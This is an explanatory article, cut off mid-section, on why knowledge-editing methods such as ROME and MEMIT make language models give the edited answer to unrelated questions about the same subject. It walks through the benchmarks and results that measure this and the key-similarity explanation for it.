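# Overfitting in knowledge editing: why edited language models give the new answer to other questions about the same subject

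## How a fact is edited into a language model

Knowledge editing techniques change a single fact in a trained language model without retraining it. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) use Microsoft as an example in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*. An unedited model completes "Microsoft is founded by" with "Bill Gates". An editor changes some of the model's weights, the numbers set by training, so that the answer becomes "Steve Jobs". The edited model now names Jobs when asked who founded Microsoft. But when asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended, it may answer "Steve Jobs" again instead of naming a college.

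People edit facts in a language model because facts go out of date and retraining a large model for every correction costs too much. *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (Zhu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) also lists removing private information and unwanted biases as reasons.

Researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of a subject s (Microsoft), a relation r (founded by) and an object o (Bill Gates). An edit (s, r, o → o*) replaces o with a new object o*, the edit target (here Steve Jobs). A triple states a fact in only one direction. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) point out in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same statement reversed, so changing both takes two edits. Editing overfit, the fault in the college example, is a raised probability of o* on questions that mention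 the subject or the relation but have another correct answer.

### The parts of a transformer that an edit touches

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The models in this literature are transformers, the standard network design for language models. Some early editing experiments used BERT, which uses the text on both sides of a token, but most later ones use GPT-style transformers, which work from left to right, so what they compute at each token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. In "Microsoft is founded by", for example, what the network computes at "Microsoft" can't depend on "is founded by".

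At each position the model keeps a running vector, the hidden state. It starts as a representation of the token alone and then passes up through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL (a model of 1.5 billion parameters) and 28 in GPT-J (6 billion), the two models on which much of the early work ran. Every layer adds two contributions:

hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

Here hˡ is the hidden state after layer l, and aˡ and mˡ are the outputs of that layer's attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention is the only component that moves information between positions, and it gives some earlier tokens more weight than others. The MLP is a small network that processes each position separately. Its first matrix expands the hidden state into a longer vector, a nonlinear function transforms that vector, and a second matrix, W, maps the result to mˡ. The model computes its prediction from the last token's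 hidden state after the final layer.

One family of editors, locate-then-edit, treats W as a lookup table. The input vector is the key, which identifies the subject, and the output vector is the value, which the layer adds to the hidden state. The idea comes from 1970s work on linear associative memories, in which a single matrix can store many pairs of a key k and a value v, provided that Wk ≈ v for each pair. If W does store facts this way, changing a fact means changing the value that one key retrieves.

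### Finding the layer to change

The family began with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Meng and colleagues first looked for where GPT-2 XL retrieves a fact, with an experiment they call causal tracing. They took 1,000 facts that the model completes correctly and recorded its hidden states on each. Then they ran the same prompts with random noise added to the subject's tokens, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 percent to about 8.5 percent. Finally, they repeated the noisy runs while restoring one clean hidden state at a time, to measure how much each one raised that probability.

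Restoring states near the end of the prompt recovered a lot, as expected so close to the prediction. More surprisingly, restoring a single state earlier in the prompt, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. MLPs seemed to account for most of this effect. Restoring ten consecutive layers of MLP output there recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention output at the same token recovered only 1.6. Individual facts depart from these averages. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" hardly mattered.

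This led them to propose that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention in higher layers carries the result to the end of the prompt. ROME is based on that hypothesis and edits a single layer, which is layer 18 in GPT-2 XL and layer 5 in GPT-J.

### ROME step by step

ROME first needs a key k* that stands for the subject. It runs text ending in "Microsoft" through the model and reads off the vector entering W at the subject's last token. That vector shifts a little with whatever comes before the subject, so ROME puts N different random prefixes in front and averages:

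k* = (1/N) Σⱼ k(xⱼ + s)

Here xⱼ is a prefix, s is the subject, and k(·) is the vector that the chosen layer computes at the final token. The published settings use twenty prefixes, ten that are five tokens long and ten that are ten tokens long. Without the prefixes, ROME's overall score on its paper's own benchmark drops from 89.2 to 86.1.

ROME next computes a value v* that will make the model output "Steve Jobs". It freezes all the weights, replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token with a trial vector z, and adjusts z by gradient descent for at most twenty steps to minimise the sum of two terms. The first is −log P(o* | xⱼ + p), averaged over the prefixes xⱼ, where p is the editing prompt "Microsoft is founded by". This term shrinks as the edit target o* becomes more probable. The second term penalises any change in how the model continues "Microsoft is a", and is meant to keep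 the model describing Microsoft as a company after the edit. It uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The final z becomes v*.

This penalty is meant to prevent what Meng and colleagues call "essence drift", but it only partly succeeds. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL described the game as a long-standing standard for Microsoft Office. The objective includes only two prompts, the editing prompt and "Microsoft is a", so it would not directly penalize a v* that also made "Steve Jobs" likely after "Microsoft has its headquarters in".

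The last step writes the pair (k*, v*) into the weights:

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

- W is the layer's second matrix before the edit, and Ŵ is the same matrix after it.
- Wk* is the value that the layer currently returns for the subject, so v* − Wk* is the gap between what the layer returns and what the edit requires.
- C is a table of how the components of ordinary keys vary together (formally KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys). Meng and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 keys that the model produces on Wikipedia text.
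- C⁻¹k* is the subject's key after multiplication by the inverse of C. This turns the edit away from directions that ordinary text uses heavily and towards directions more peculiar to this subject.
- The raised ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. A column times a row gives a matrix of rank one, the simplest kind of matrix there is, hence the name of the method.
- The denominator, (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*, is a single number that sets the size of the change.

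The formula solves a constrained fitting problem. ROME assumes that training left W as the best least-squares fit to all the pairs it already stores. It then finds the matrix that fits those pairs as closely as possible while satisfying Ŵk* = v* exactly. Multiplying both sides of the formula by k* confirms that the condition holds, because the row times k* cancels the denominator and the two Wk* terms then cancel, leaving v*.

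The edit shifts the layer's output for any key k by the vector v* − Wk*, multiplied by (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*). This factor is 1 for the edited key and should be close to 0 for the key of an unrelated subject, so the output for a sentence about Amazon should barely change. A different question about Microsoft produces nearly the same key as the edited fact, so its output shifts by nearly the same amount. The whole procedure takes about two seconds per fact for GPT-2 XL on one graphics card.

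### Other editors

ROME changes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, built MEMIT to insert thousands together. MEMIT spreads the change over several consecutive layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds a hidden state for the highest of these layers that makes o* likely, using the subject's last token as ROME does. Then, at each layer from the lowest up, it divides the remaining difference from that hidden state by the number of layers left and writes that share into the MLP. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the two methods as versions of one objective, preserving old pairs while memorising new ones. ROME imposes the new pair as an equality constraint, while MEMIT minimises the squared error over old and new pairs together, which allows a direct solution for a whole batch. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J,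 MEMIT had made the new object likelier than the old one on 98.9 percent of editing prompts, compared with 50.2 percent for ROME applied one fact after another.

AlphaEdit restricts the direction of the weight change. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, compute keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and make them the columns of a matrix K₀. From K₀ they derive a projection P, which removes the part of any proposed change Δ that would act on those keys. Since ΔPK₀ = 0, (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, so the layer returns its old values for every fact in the sample. (In practice the equality is approximate, because the method treats small numbers as zero.) The edit can change the value for its own subject only if that subject's key lies at least partly outside the directions that P removes. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the method's main editing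 scores on the original models, but found that performance degrades after about 5,000 successive edits and that the advantage carries over unevenly to newer models such as Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 and Phi-3.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, still sort the field into three families, of which locate-then-edit is the most popular. Fine-tuning (FT) is the oldest and crudest. It continues ordinary training by gradient descent on the new fact alone, without working out a key or a value. Zhu and colleagues found that unrestricted fine-tuning gave high accuracy on the changed facts and almost none on the rest. Their remedy, norm-limited fine-tuning (FT-L), lets each weight move only a small distance from its starting value. If the limit is too small, the model does not learn the new fact, and if it is too large, the method becomes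 plain fine-tuning again. In the ROME comparison on GPT-2 XL, FT-L could move each weight by at most 0.0005 and changed only the MLP weights of one layer.

The remaining family of methods trains a separate model to make the edits. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced MEND, a set of small auxiliary networks that convert the gradient used in fine-tuning into a more targeted weight change. The gradient for a large matrix is very large, but for a single token it factors into two vectors, so MEND operates on those. During training, each example edit comes with a rephrased question, to which the edited model should give the new answer, and an unrelated question, on which its predictions should not change. The unrelated question is chosen at random (for an edit about the British prime minister, it might be "What team does Messi play for?"), so MEND is almost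 never trained to leave other facts about the edited subject unchanged.

### What the usual scores measure

CounterFact, introduced in the ROME paper to compare editors, is a collection of 21,919 false facts with test prompts. In one record, the edit changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. Three scores have become standard, and each is the share of test prompts on which one probability exceeds another.

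Efficacy uses the editing prompt p(s, r), which states the subject and relation, and counts a success when the new object is more likely than the old one, P(o* | p(s, r)) > P(o | p(s, r)). The paraphrase score applies the same test to rewordings of that prompt. The neighbourhood score uses prompts about other subjects s′ for which the old object is the true answer, so the old object should be more likely than the new one (P(o | p(s′, r)) > P(o* | p(s′, r))). This score is the usual measure of locality, the extent to which facts that should not change stay unchanged.

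| Score | Prompt from the Gazi University record | Subject | Relation | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The headquarters of Gazi University is in | edited | edited | Glasgow likelier than Ankara |
| Paraphrase | Gazi University is headquartered in | edited | edited | Glasgow likelier than Ankara |
| Neighbourhood | Agricultural Bank is headquartered in | another | edited | Ankara likelier than Glasgow |

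All three tests are direct completion tests, which compare the probabilities of given answers as continuations of a prompt, without a chat format or room for the model to reason. They also all test the same relation. The record's two paraphrases and ten neighbourhood prompts are all about where an organisation has its headquarters. A second published record, which changes the American football player Percy Snow's position from linebacker to goaltender, follows the same pattern. Its neighbourhood prompts are about the positions of other linebackers, and none of its prompts is about where Snow was born.

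The neighbourhood score detects relation overfitting, in which the model gives the edit target in answer to questions about the same relation but a different subject. For neighbours, Meng and colleagues wanted subjects close to the edited one inside the model, because the edit is most likely to damage those. They criticised an older question-answering benchmark, zsRE, for testing damage on a randomly chosen fact. None of the prompts tests for subject overfitting, in which the model gives the edit target in answer to questions about the same subject but a different relation. A model that answered "Glasgow" to every question about Gazi University, including when it was founded, would lose nothing on any of the three scores.

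CounterFact's further measures, which examine free text, do not fill the gap. The reference score measures how closely the vocabulary of a passage the edited model writes about the subject matches that of Wikipedia articles on things that share the new object. A passage that mentioned Glasgow in every sentence might well score higher for it. The ROME paper, "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT", reports that reading the generated text revealed stray changes to the subject, and notes that such changes are hard to detect with numbers.

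ROME's own tests therefore seemed to leave little room for improvement in 2022. On GPT-J it scored 99.9 percent for efficacy, 99.1 for paraphrase and 78.9 for neighbourhood, where the unedited model scores only 83.0. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the same three scores for the same method and model, but also tests other relations of the edited subject. On those prompts, the edited model rated the true answer likelier than the edit target in only about 12 percent of cases. In one example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, the model completes "The color of Eiffel Tower is" with "New York".

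## Tests that expose the failure and what they found

The standard CounterFact scores do not cover other facts about the edited subject. Researchers began testing for this in 2023 with two new benchmarks. One placed the edited fact just before an unrelated prompt, and the other tested the subject's remaining facts. EVOKE, which introduced the term "editing overfit", combined the two approaches in October 2024, and a rerun on newer models followed in October 2026.

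### Two benchmarks from 2023

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, used the editing method ROME to make GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. When a prompt first mentioned the Louvre, the edited model completed even "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Related words such as "Vatican" also became more likely. They called such side effects "loud facts". CounterFact does not detect them because its neighbourhood prompts do not mention the edited subject and its neighbourhood score compares only the old and new objects.

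Their own benchmark, CounterFact+, makes one change to the neighbourhood test, which is to put the edited fact in front of each prompt. "The native language of Montesquieu is" becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The right answer is still French, and the scoring is the same as before. These are the neighbourhood scores for GPT-J:

| GPT-J | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
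|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| FT-L | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The unedited model also loses 20 points, which Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suspect is due to recency bias, a tendency of language models to repeat recent text from the prompt. ROME loses 46 points, more than twice as many, and its score on GPT-2 XL falls from 0.76 to 0.14.

Two further measurements suggest that recency bias is not the main cause. One is the average margin by which the right answer leads the edit target in probability. Adding the prefix raised this margin from 0.07 to 0.11 in unedited GPT-J, but after a ROME edit it turned a lead of 0.05 into a deficit of 0.12. The other measurement compares the edited and unedited models' whole predictions on the same prompt:

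NKL = Σ_w P(w) log(P(w) / P*(w))

Here w runs over every token in the vocabulary, P is the unedited model's probability, and P* is the edited model's. Both models receive the same prefix, so any tendency they share should largely cancel out. Adding the prefix still multiplied this divergence by about 5 for ROME and 11 for MEMIT, compared with 1.6 for FT-L.

FT-L performs best on CounterFact+ for all three models tested, but it also generalises poorly to paraphrases, so part of its advantage may be that the edit is weak. More seriously, each CounterFact+ prompt contains the edited subject, relation and target together, so it is impossible to tell from a low score which of them triggers the wrong answer.

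Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, directly tested other facts about the subject. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, mostly tests facts that should change along with the edit. If Lionel Messi joins a new team, his league and country of residence may also change. But two of its six criteria cover facts that should stay the same. After an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should still list Tyka Nelson as a sibling and name the same mother.

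Cohen and colleagues call this criterion "relation specificity", but in the EVOKE benchmark that term refers to questions about a different subject. Questions like the one about Prince's mother fall under "subject specificity" in EVOKE. From here on, both terms have their EVOKE meanings.

To find facts under other relations that an edit should not change, Cohen and colleagues listed by hand, for each of 54 relations, the other relations that depend on it. For example, a person's siblings, aunts and uncles depend on who the mother is. For each edit, they took the subject's other facts from Wikidata, a public database, and kept those whose relations were not on the edited relation's list. They discarded failed edits and questions the model had answered wrongly before the edit. The model could write up to 20 tokens, and an answer counted as correct if it contained the right name.

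Because of this filtering, an unedited model would score 100 percent. After ROME edits to popular subjects, accuracy on these questions was 18.5 percent for GPT-2 XL and 20.6 percent for LLaMA 7B, though GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, scored 50.8 percent. LLaMA scored 78.0 percent when its weights were left unchanged and the prompt gave the new fact after the words "Imagine that". So most of the damage seems to come from changing the weights rather than from asking the model to accept something false.

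These accuracy figures don't show what wrong answers the models gave. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures for each model and method, drawn from the whole benchmark. For ROME on LLaMA, 45 percent were abstentions such as "unknown", 34.5 percent were wrong names or unrelated text, and the rest repeated the original object. RippleEdits shows that edited models lose other facts about the subject. It doesn't show how often they answer "Steve Jobs" instead, because the sorting had no separate category for the edit target.

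### Measuring the pull of the edit target

Zhang and colleagues measured that directly. They define five metrics for an edited model's response to a prompt. In the formulas, ans is the correct answer after the edit and ori is the correct answer before it.

- **Direct probability (DP)** is P(o* | prompt), the probability of the edit target.
- **Correct answer probability (CAP)** is P(ans | prompt).
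- **Original answer probability (OAP)** is P(ori | prompt).
- **Editing overfit score (EOS)** is the share of prompts on which P(ans | prompt) > P(o* | prompt).
- **Answer modify score (AMS)** is the share of prompts on which P(ans | prompt) > P(ori | prompt).

In the results, the first three are averages over all prompts. A higher EOS is better because it means the correct answer beats the edit target more often. Zhang and colleagues' written description reverses this, defining EOS as the share of cases in which the target wins, but their formula and tables follow the definition above.

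Their pilot experiment used CounterFactPlus (a different dataset from CounterFact+), a set of multi-hop questions that Yao and colleagues published in 2023. A multi-hop question requires the model to combine the edited fact with another fact, as in the question about which college Microsoft's founder attended. Unedited GPT-J gave the edit target an average probability of 0.27 percent on these questions. The average rose to 41.03 percent after editing with ROME and to 25.80 percent after editing with MEMIT. EOS fell from 94.16 to 34.91 under ROME.

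In the pilot, ROME also raised the probability of the correct new answer from 5.20 to 17.96 percent. AMS rose from 30.66 to 80.92, meaning the new answer was now usually more probable than the old one. The edit did carry over to questions that depend on it, but the probability of the edit target rose even more. A benchmark that recorded only whether the final answer was right would make it look as if the model had ignored the new fact.

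### How EVOKE works

EVOKE has two recall tasks, which test whether the edit worked, and four overfit tasks, in which the correct answer has nothing to do with the edit target. Zhang and colleagues illustrate all six with the Microsoft edit:

| Task | Example after the edit to Steve Jobs | Correct answer | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Who is the founder of Microsoft? | Steve Jobs | 1,489 |
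| Paraphrase | Who established Microsoft? | Steve Jobs | 2,062 |
| Multi-hop reasoning | Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend? | Reed College | 822 |
| Prefix distraction | Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs. Who is the founder of Amazon? | Jeff Bezos | 10,310 |
| Subject specificity | When was Microsoft founded? | 1975 | 458 |
| Relation specificity | Who is the founder of Amazon? | Jeff Bezos | 10,310 |

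Most of the prompts are unfinished statements, and only the multi-hop items are full questions. One edit changes the origin of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia, and its subject-specificity prompt is "The profession of Spike Hughes is".

The overfit tasks separate triggers that CounterFact+ mixes together. A model that gives the edit target whenever the subject appears will fail on subject specificity, and one that gives it whenever the relation appears will fail on relation specificity. Multi-hop reasoning and prefix distraction test whether the subject and relation together trigger the target, even when the prompt as a whole calls for a different answer. In three of the four tasks, the edit leaves the correct answer unchanged, so OAP and CAP are the same. For the recall tasks, the benchmark reports AMS, which in that case is the usual comparison of the new object with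 the old one.

Most of the data come from existing collections. The relation-specificity prompts come from CounterFact, and the prefix-distraction prompts are the same prompts with the edited fact added in front, as in CounterFact+. The multi-hop questions come from CounterFactPlus, which did not include the answers that were correct before each edit. Zhang and colleagues generated those answers with GPT-4o and checked that unedited GPT-J could recall them. They also reworded questions that gave away what kind of answer to expect. EVOKE's multi-hop results for GPT-J match the pilot's to the second decimal place, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

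The 458 subject-specificity prompts come from the part of RippleEdits about popular subjects. With that many prompts, the sampling error on a percentage is under five points either way, which is small compared with the effects below. The subject and relation tasks also appear to test different edits. Each CounterFact record has two paraphrases and ten neighbourhood prompts, so EVOKE's 2,062 paraphrases and 10,310 relation-specificity prompts probably come from 1,031 CounterFact edits. That leaves 458 of the 1,489 edits, one for each subject-specificity prompt. A gap between the two tasks' scores may therefore partly reflect the choice of edits. Comparing each score with the unedited model's score on the same task reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

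### Results on GPT-J

The table gives percentages for GPT-J. Paraphrase scores are AMS, and show how well each edit survived rewording.

| Editor | Paraphrase | Subject specificity: DP | Subject specificity: EOS | Relation specificity: DP | Relation specificity: EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 15.47 | 0.63 | 80.35 | 0.31 | 84.28 |
| ROME | 99.27 | 54.15 | 6.77 | 2.51 | 79.64 |
| MEMIT | 95.23 | 33.45 | 17.69 | 0.95 | 82.14 |
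| MEND | 54.17 | 12.09 | 33.84 | 13.33 | 53.09 |
| FT | 97.73 | unclear | unclear | 56.46 | 9.74 |
| FT-L | 45.44 | 0.93 | 77.07 | 1.40 | 80.24 |

Before any edit, GPT-J preferred the correct answer to the future edit target on 368 of the 458 subject-specificity prompts (80.35 percent). After ROME, it did so on 31. The target's average probability rose from 0.63 percent to 54.15 percent, while the correct answer's fell from 6.95 percent to 1.80 percent, making the target about thirty times as probable as the correct answer. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested other relations.

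Editing had little effect on questions about other subjects. On those questions, ROME raised the target's average probability only from 0.31 to 2.51 percent, and EOS fell by less than five points. MEMIT shows the same pattern in a milder form. We would expect this pattern from methods that look up the edit by a key for the subject.

Fine-tuning and MEND also overfit to the relation. After plain fine-tuning, GPT-J gave the edit target an average probability of 56.46 percent on questions about other subjects, and it rated the correct answer more likely than the target on fewer than one prompt in ten. MEND raised the target's probability by similar amounts on questions about the edited subject and questions about other subjects. Zhang and colleagues suggest this happens because these methods train a link from the whole prompt to the target, whereas ROME and MEMIT mainly change how the model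 represents the subject.

The published subject-specificity figures for fine-tuning on GPT-J (DP 37.5, CAP 0.38, EOS 61.5) are probably misprinted. They would mean that the correct answer beats the target on most prompts despite being, on average, about a hundred times less probable. That is possible, but it fits badly with fine-tuning's other results. The DP and EOS values may have been swapped, which would make DP 61.5 and EOS 37.5. The paper doesn't include enough information to confirm this, so it is safest to leave the row out of comparisons.

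FT-L seems to avoid overfitting, with scores close to the unedited model's, but its edits carried over to fewer than half of the paraphrases. An edit that changes little will also do little damage, so overfitting scores are informative only for editors that also pass the recall tasks. MEND has a paraphrase score of only 54.17 percent and still clearly overfits.

### When the target wins but is not the answer

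EOS compares two answers that the benchmark picked in advance, and the model might give neither. For example, MEND's EOS of 33.84 on subject specificity with GPT-J means that the edit target was more probable than the correct answer on about two thirds of the prompts. But the target's probability averaged only 12.09 percent, so it can have passed 50 percent on at most a quarter of all the prompts. It ranked higher mostly because the correct answer was improbable too, at 6.80 percent on average. We don't know what the model would have written on the other prompts. ROME's average target probability of 54.15 percent is much stronger evidence that the model would answer with the target.

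Zhang and colleagues also print text generated by the edited models after an edit that moves the town of Bhamdoun from Lebanon to Portugal. The question is "What is the capital city of the country where Bhamdoun is located?", and the correct answer is now Lisbon. GPT-J repeats "Portugal" over and over after fine-tuning and also answers "Portugal" after MEMIT. After ROME it answers "Portugal", then adds that the matter is more complicated and names Lisbon as the capital, so the model still had the fact it needed. The FT-L and MEND versions answer "Bhamdoun, France" and "Baghdad, Iraq", which are wrong but unrelated to the edit target. This is only one test case, but it shows that a low score can reflect very different kinds of failure.

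Prefix distraction results need careful interpretation because unedited models already fail many of the prompts. Before any edit, GPT-J preferred the correct answer on only 64.81 percent of them, and GPT-2 XL on 54.58 percent. Each prompt contains the edit target, so a model that just repeats recent words will look as if it has overfitted. The edit can explain only the further drop, which was from 64.81 to 32.57 percent for GPT-J edited with ROME.

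That fall seems to be reproducible. On GPT-J, the unedited model scores 0.63 on CounterFact+ and 64.81 percent on EVOKE, FT-L scores 0.54 and 56.30 percent, ROME 0.33 and 32.57 percent, and MEMIT 0.40 and 39.32 percent. The two benchmarks share source data and editing code, so this agreement is more a check on the measurements than an independent test of the phenomenon.

The results clearly disagree only for MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, which scored 0.32 on CounterFact+ and 20.55 percent on EVOKE. Zhang and colleagues found that many of MEMIT's edits failed on that model, and raised the cap on the size of the change from a factor of 0.75 to 1.25. The stronger edits may explain the lower score, although other differences between the two setups could also contribute.

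### Newer models, and the 2026 rerun

Subject overfitting also occurs in models that knew the subjects well before editing. Llama-2-7B, the most capable model in the original EVOKE experiments, preferred the correct answer on 97.38 percent of subject-specificity prompts before editing, compared with 80.35 percent for GPT-J. ROME cut Llama-2-7B's score to 45.63 percent and MEMIT cut it to 23.36 percent. On relation specificity, both edited models stayed within five points of the unedited model's 82.92 percent.

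In October 2026 Ye and colleagues ran EVOKE again on newer models, all instruction-tuned or chat versions. They made one edit at a time, so the results do not reflect damage that builds up over many edits. They report an overfit rate, the percentage of prompts on which P(o* | prompt) > P(ans | prompt). Apart from ties, this is 100 minus EOS, so lower is better.

| Model | Question about | Unedited | FT | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
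|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | same subject | 2.18 | 88.21 | 25.98 | 57.42 | 72.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | other subject | 10.44 | 92.22 | 60.12 | 15.50 | 18.28 |
| Mistral-7B | same subject | 2.40 | 99.78 | 24.02 | 50.87 | 70.31 |
| Mistral-7B | other subject | 16.16 | 98.40 | 50.03 | 19.39 | 21.15 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | same subject | 6.33 | 91.70 | 51.31 | 67.25 | 75.33 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | other subject | 13.79 | 93.11 | 84.36 | 18.35 | 18.60 |

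The split between subject and relation is as clear as on GPT-J. After a MEMIT edit, the target beats the correct answer on 70 to 75 percent of questions about the same subject and on 18 to 21 percent of questions about other subjects. On Llama-3.1-8B, the edit raises the rate over the unedited model by about 71 percentage points for the same subject and 8 for other subjects. Ye and colleagues describe the effect on other subjects as virtually no overfitting, which slightly understates it, because MEMIT raises that rate by 5 to 8 points on all three models.

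These edits would count as successful on the older tests. ROME and MEMIT made the new answer more likely than the old one on at least 98.9 percent of efficacy prompts and 95.1 percent of paraphrases.

Some details changed with the newer models. MEMIT overfitted to the subject less than ROME on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, but more on Llama-2-7B and all three models in the table, so its apparent advantage in the 2024 results doesn't hold in general. On the newer models, MEND does considerably worse on questions about other subjects than on questions about the same subject, whereas on GPT-J it raised the target's probability about equally for both. Fine-tuning fails in almost every case.

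Ye and colleagues also tested Qwen1.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. Its same-subject rate rose from 12.88 percent before editing to 96.29 percent after ROME and 89.08 percent after MEMIT. Smaller models may be more prone to this error after editing, but this one is also older than the other Qwen model in the table, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

The prefix distraction results are also hard to interpret without the baselines, because the three larger models prefer the edit target on 30 to 36 percent of these prompts even before editing. MEMIT raises the rate from 30.91 to 72.25 percent on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 35.70 to 45.70 percent on Qwen3.5-9B. On multi-hop questions, the baselines are lower and MEMIT has a large effect on every model. It raises the rate from 6.33 to 43.43 percent on Llama-3.1-8B, from 14.23 to 45.26 percent on Mistral-7B, and from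 5.47 to 28.59 percent on Qwen3.5-9B.

The rerun shares the weakness of EOS, and more severely, because it does not report the target's average probability. One table caption refers to cases where MEMIT "outputs" the edit target, but the metric only compares two probabilities. The rate of 72.93 percent means that Llama-3.1-8B ranked the target above the correct answer on 334 of 458 prompts, which doesn't show that it would have written the target on all of them. The tests also use direct completion, although people normally use these models through a chat format. Ye and colleagues obtained many correct multi-hop answers in that format after the same kinds of edit.

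## First explanation: the edit is stored under the subject, whatever the question

A left-to-right model computes its key for "Microsoft" before it processes the rest of the question, so the edited layer receives the same key for "Microsoft was founded by" and "Microsoft is headquartered in". If an editor has replaced the value under that key with a vector that makes the model output "Steve Jobs", a question about the headquarters will retrieve the same vector.

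On this account, subject overfitting follows directly from the design of ROME and MEMIT. This fits the EVOKE results, where with both editors the new answer spread to other questions about the edited subject but barely to questions about other subjects. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds that these editors act in an early or middle layer, before the model has finished processing the relation. For example, after a ROME edit that makes the footballer Marco Reus a British citizen, the model also gives answers connected with Britain to questions about Reus's wife.

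### How much of an edit reaches another question

ROME shifts the layer's output for a key k by the gap v* − Wk*, multiplied by a share that depends on k. If the identity matrix replaces C, so that C drops out of ROME's formula, the share is

share(k) = (k* · k) / (k* · k*)

The dot product k* · k equals the lengths of the two vectors multiplied together and by the cosine of the angle between them. For keys of equal length, the lengths cancel and the share is simply the cosine. Suppose that the edit moves the layer's output by a distance of 50 for the edited fact:

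| Cosine with k* | Share of the change | Distance moved | A question that might have such a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | Microsoft is headquartered in |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 45 | In which city is the headquarters of Microsoft? |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 2 | Amazon is headquartered in |

ROME averages k* over random prefixes, so in practice even the first cosine is slightly below 1. But the editing prompt and the headquarters prompt still receive the same share, because their keys are identical. For one edit in one layer, MEMIT's least-squares version only adds 1 to the denominator, which shrinks every share in the same proportion.

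The real C changes the shares, sometimes by a lot. It replaces k* with C⁻¹k* in both dot products, which gives more weight to directions in which ordinary keys vary little. For example, the keys (0.995, 0.1) and (0.995, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98. If the variance of ordinary keys is a hundred times smaller in the second direction than in the first, C⁻¹ multiplies the second component by a hundred relative to the first, and the share falls from 0.98 to about zero.

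However, no choice of C can separate two questions that have the same key. AlphaEdit's projection has the same limit, because it must let the edit change the value stored under the edited subject's key.

### How similar the keys are

Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, measured the cosines between keys in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They wrote each fact as a statement, a natural question and an instruction. Keys for different forms of one fact had average cosines of 0.88 to 0.92, while keys for different subjects averaged about 0.04. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar pattern. By the formula above, an edit would apply almost in full to a reworded question about the same subject and hardly at all to a question about another subject.

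They conclude that C isn't needed to protect other subjects, because those subjects' keys are already nearly at right angles to the edited subject's key. Their own editor, which replaces C with the identity matrix, scored 64.8 percent for locality on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 65.3 percent for the unedited model.

However, averages can hide different subjects whose keys are very similar. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) compares keys using the real C and reports that the keys for Michael Jordan are very similar to those for some text about Kobe. In the same measurements, adding long context reduced the similarity between keys for one subject to between 0.2 and 0.9. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) derives the strict condition for a lossless edit, which is that the keys must be at right angles after adjustment by C. Near-zero cosines without that adjustment therefore suggest, but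 don't guarantee, that an edit will leave other facts unchanged.

Word order matters too. In "The founder of Microsoft is", the relation comes first, so attention can carry information about "founder" into the hidden state at "Microsoft" and change the key. Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, measured the size of this effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the average distance between keys:

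| Sentence pattern | Same subject, different relations | Different subjects |
|---|---|---|
| John Smith's [relation] is | 0.0 | 25.8 |
| The name of the [relation] of John Smith is | 10.5 | 26.2 |

When the relation comes before the subject, the keys for two questions about John Smith are about 40 percent as far apart as the keys for two different people. If all keys have roughly the same length and different subjects have a cosine of 0.04, as in the larger Qwen model, the distance of 10.5 between the two John Smith keys corresponds to a cosine of about 0.85. An edit made for one question would then still have most of its effect on the other. To test the theory directly, one could ask the same questions in both word orders after the same edit and check whether the target appears less often when the relation comes first.

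### Why one value can still give different answers

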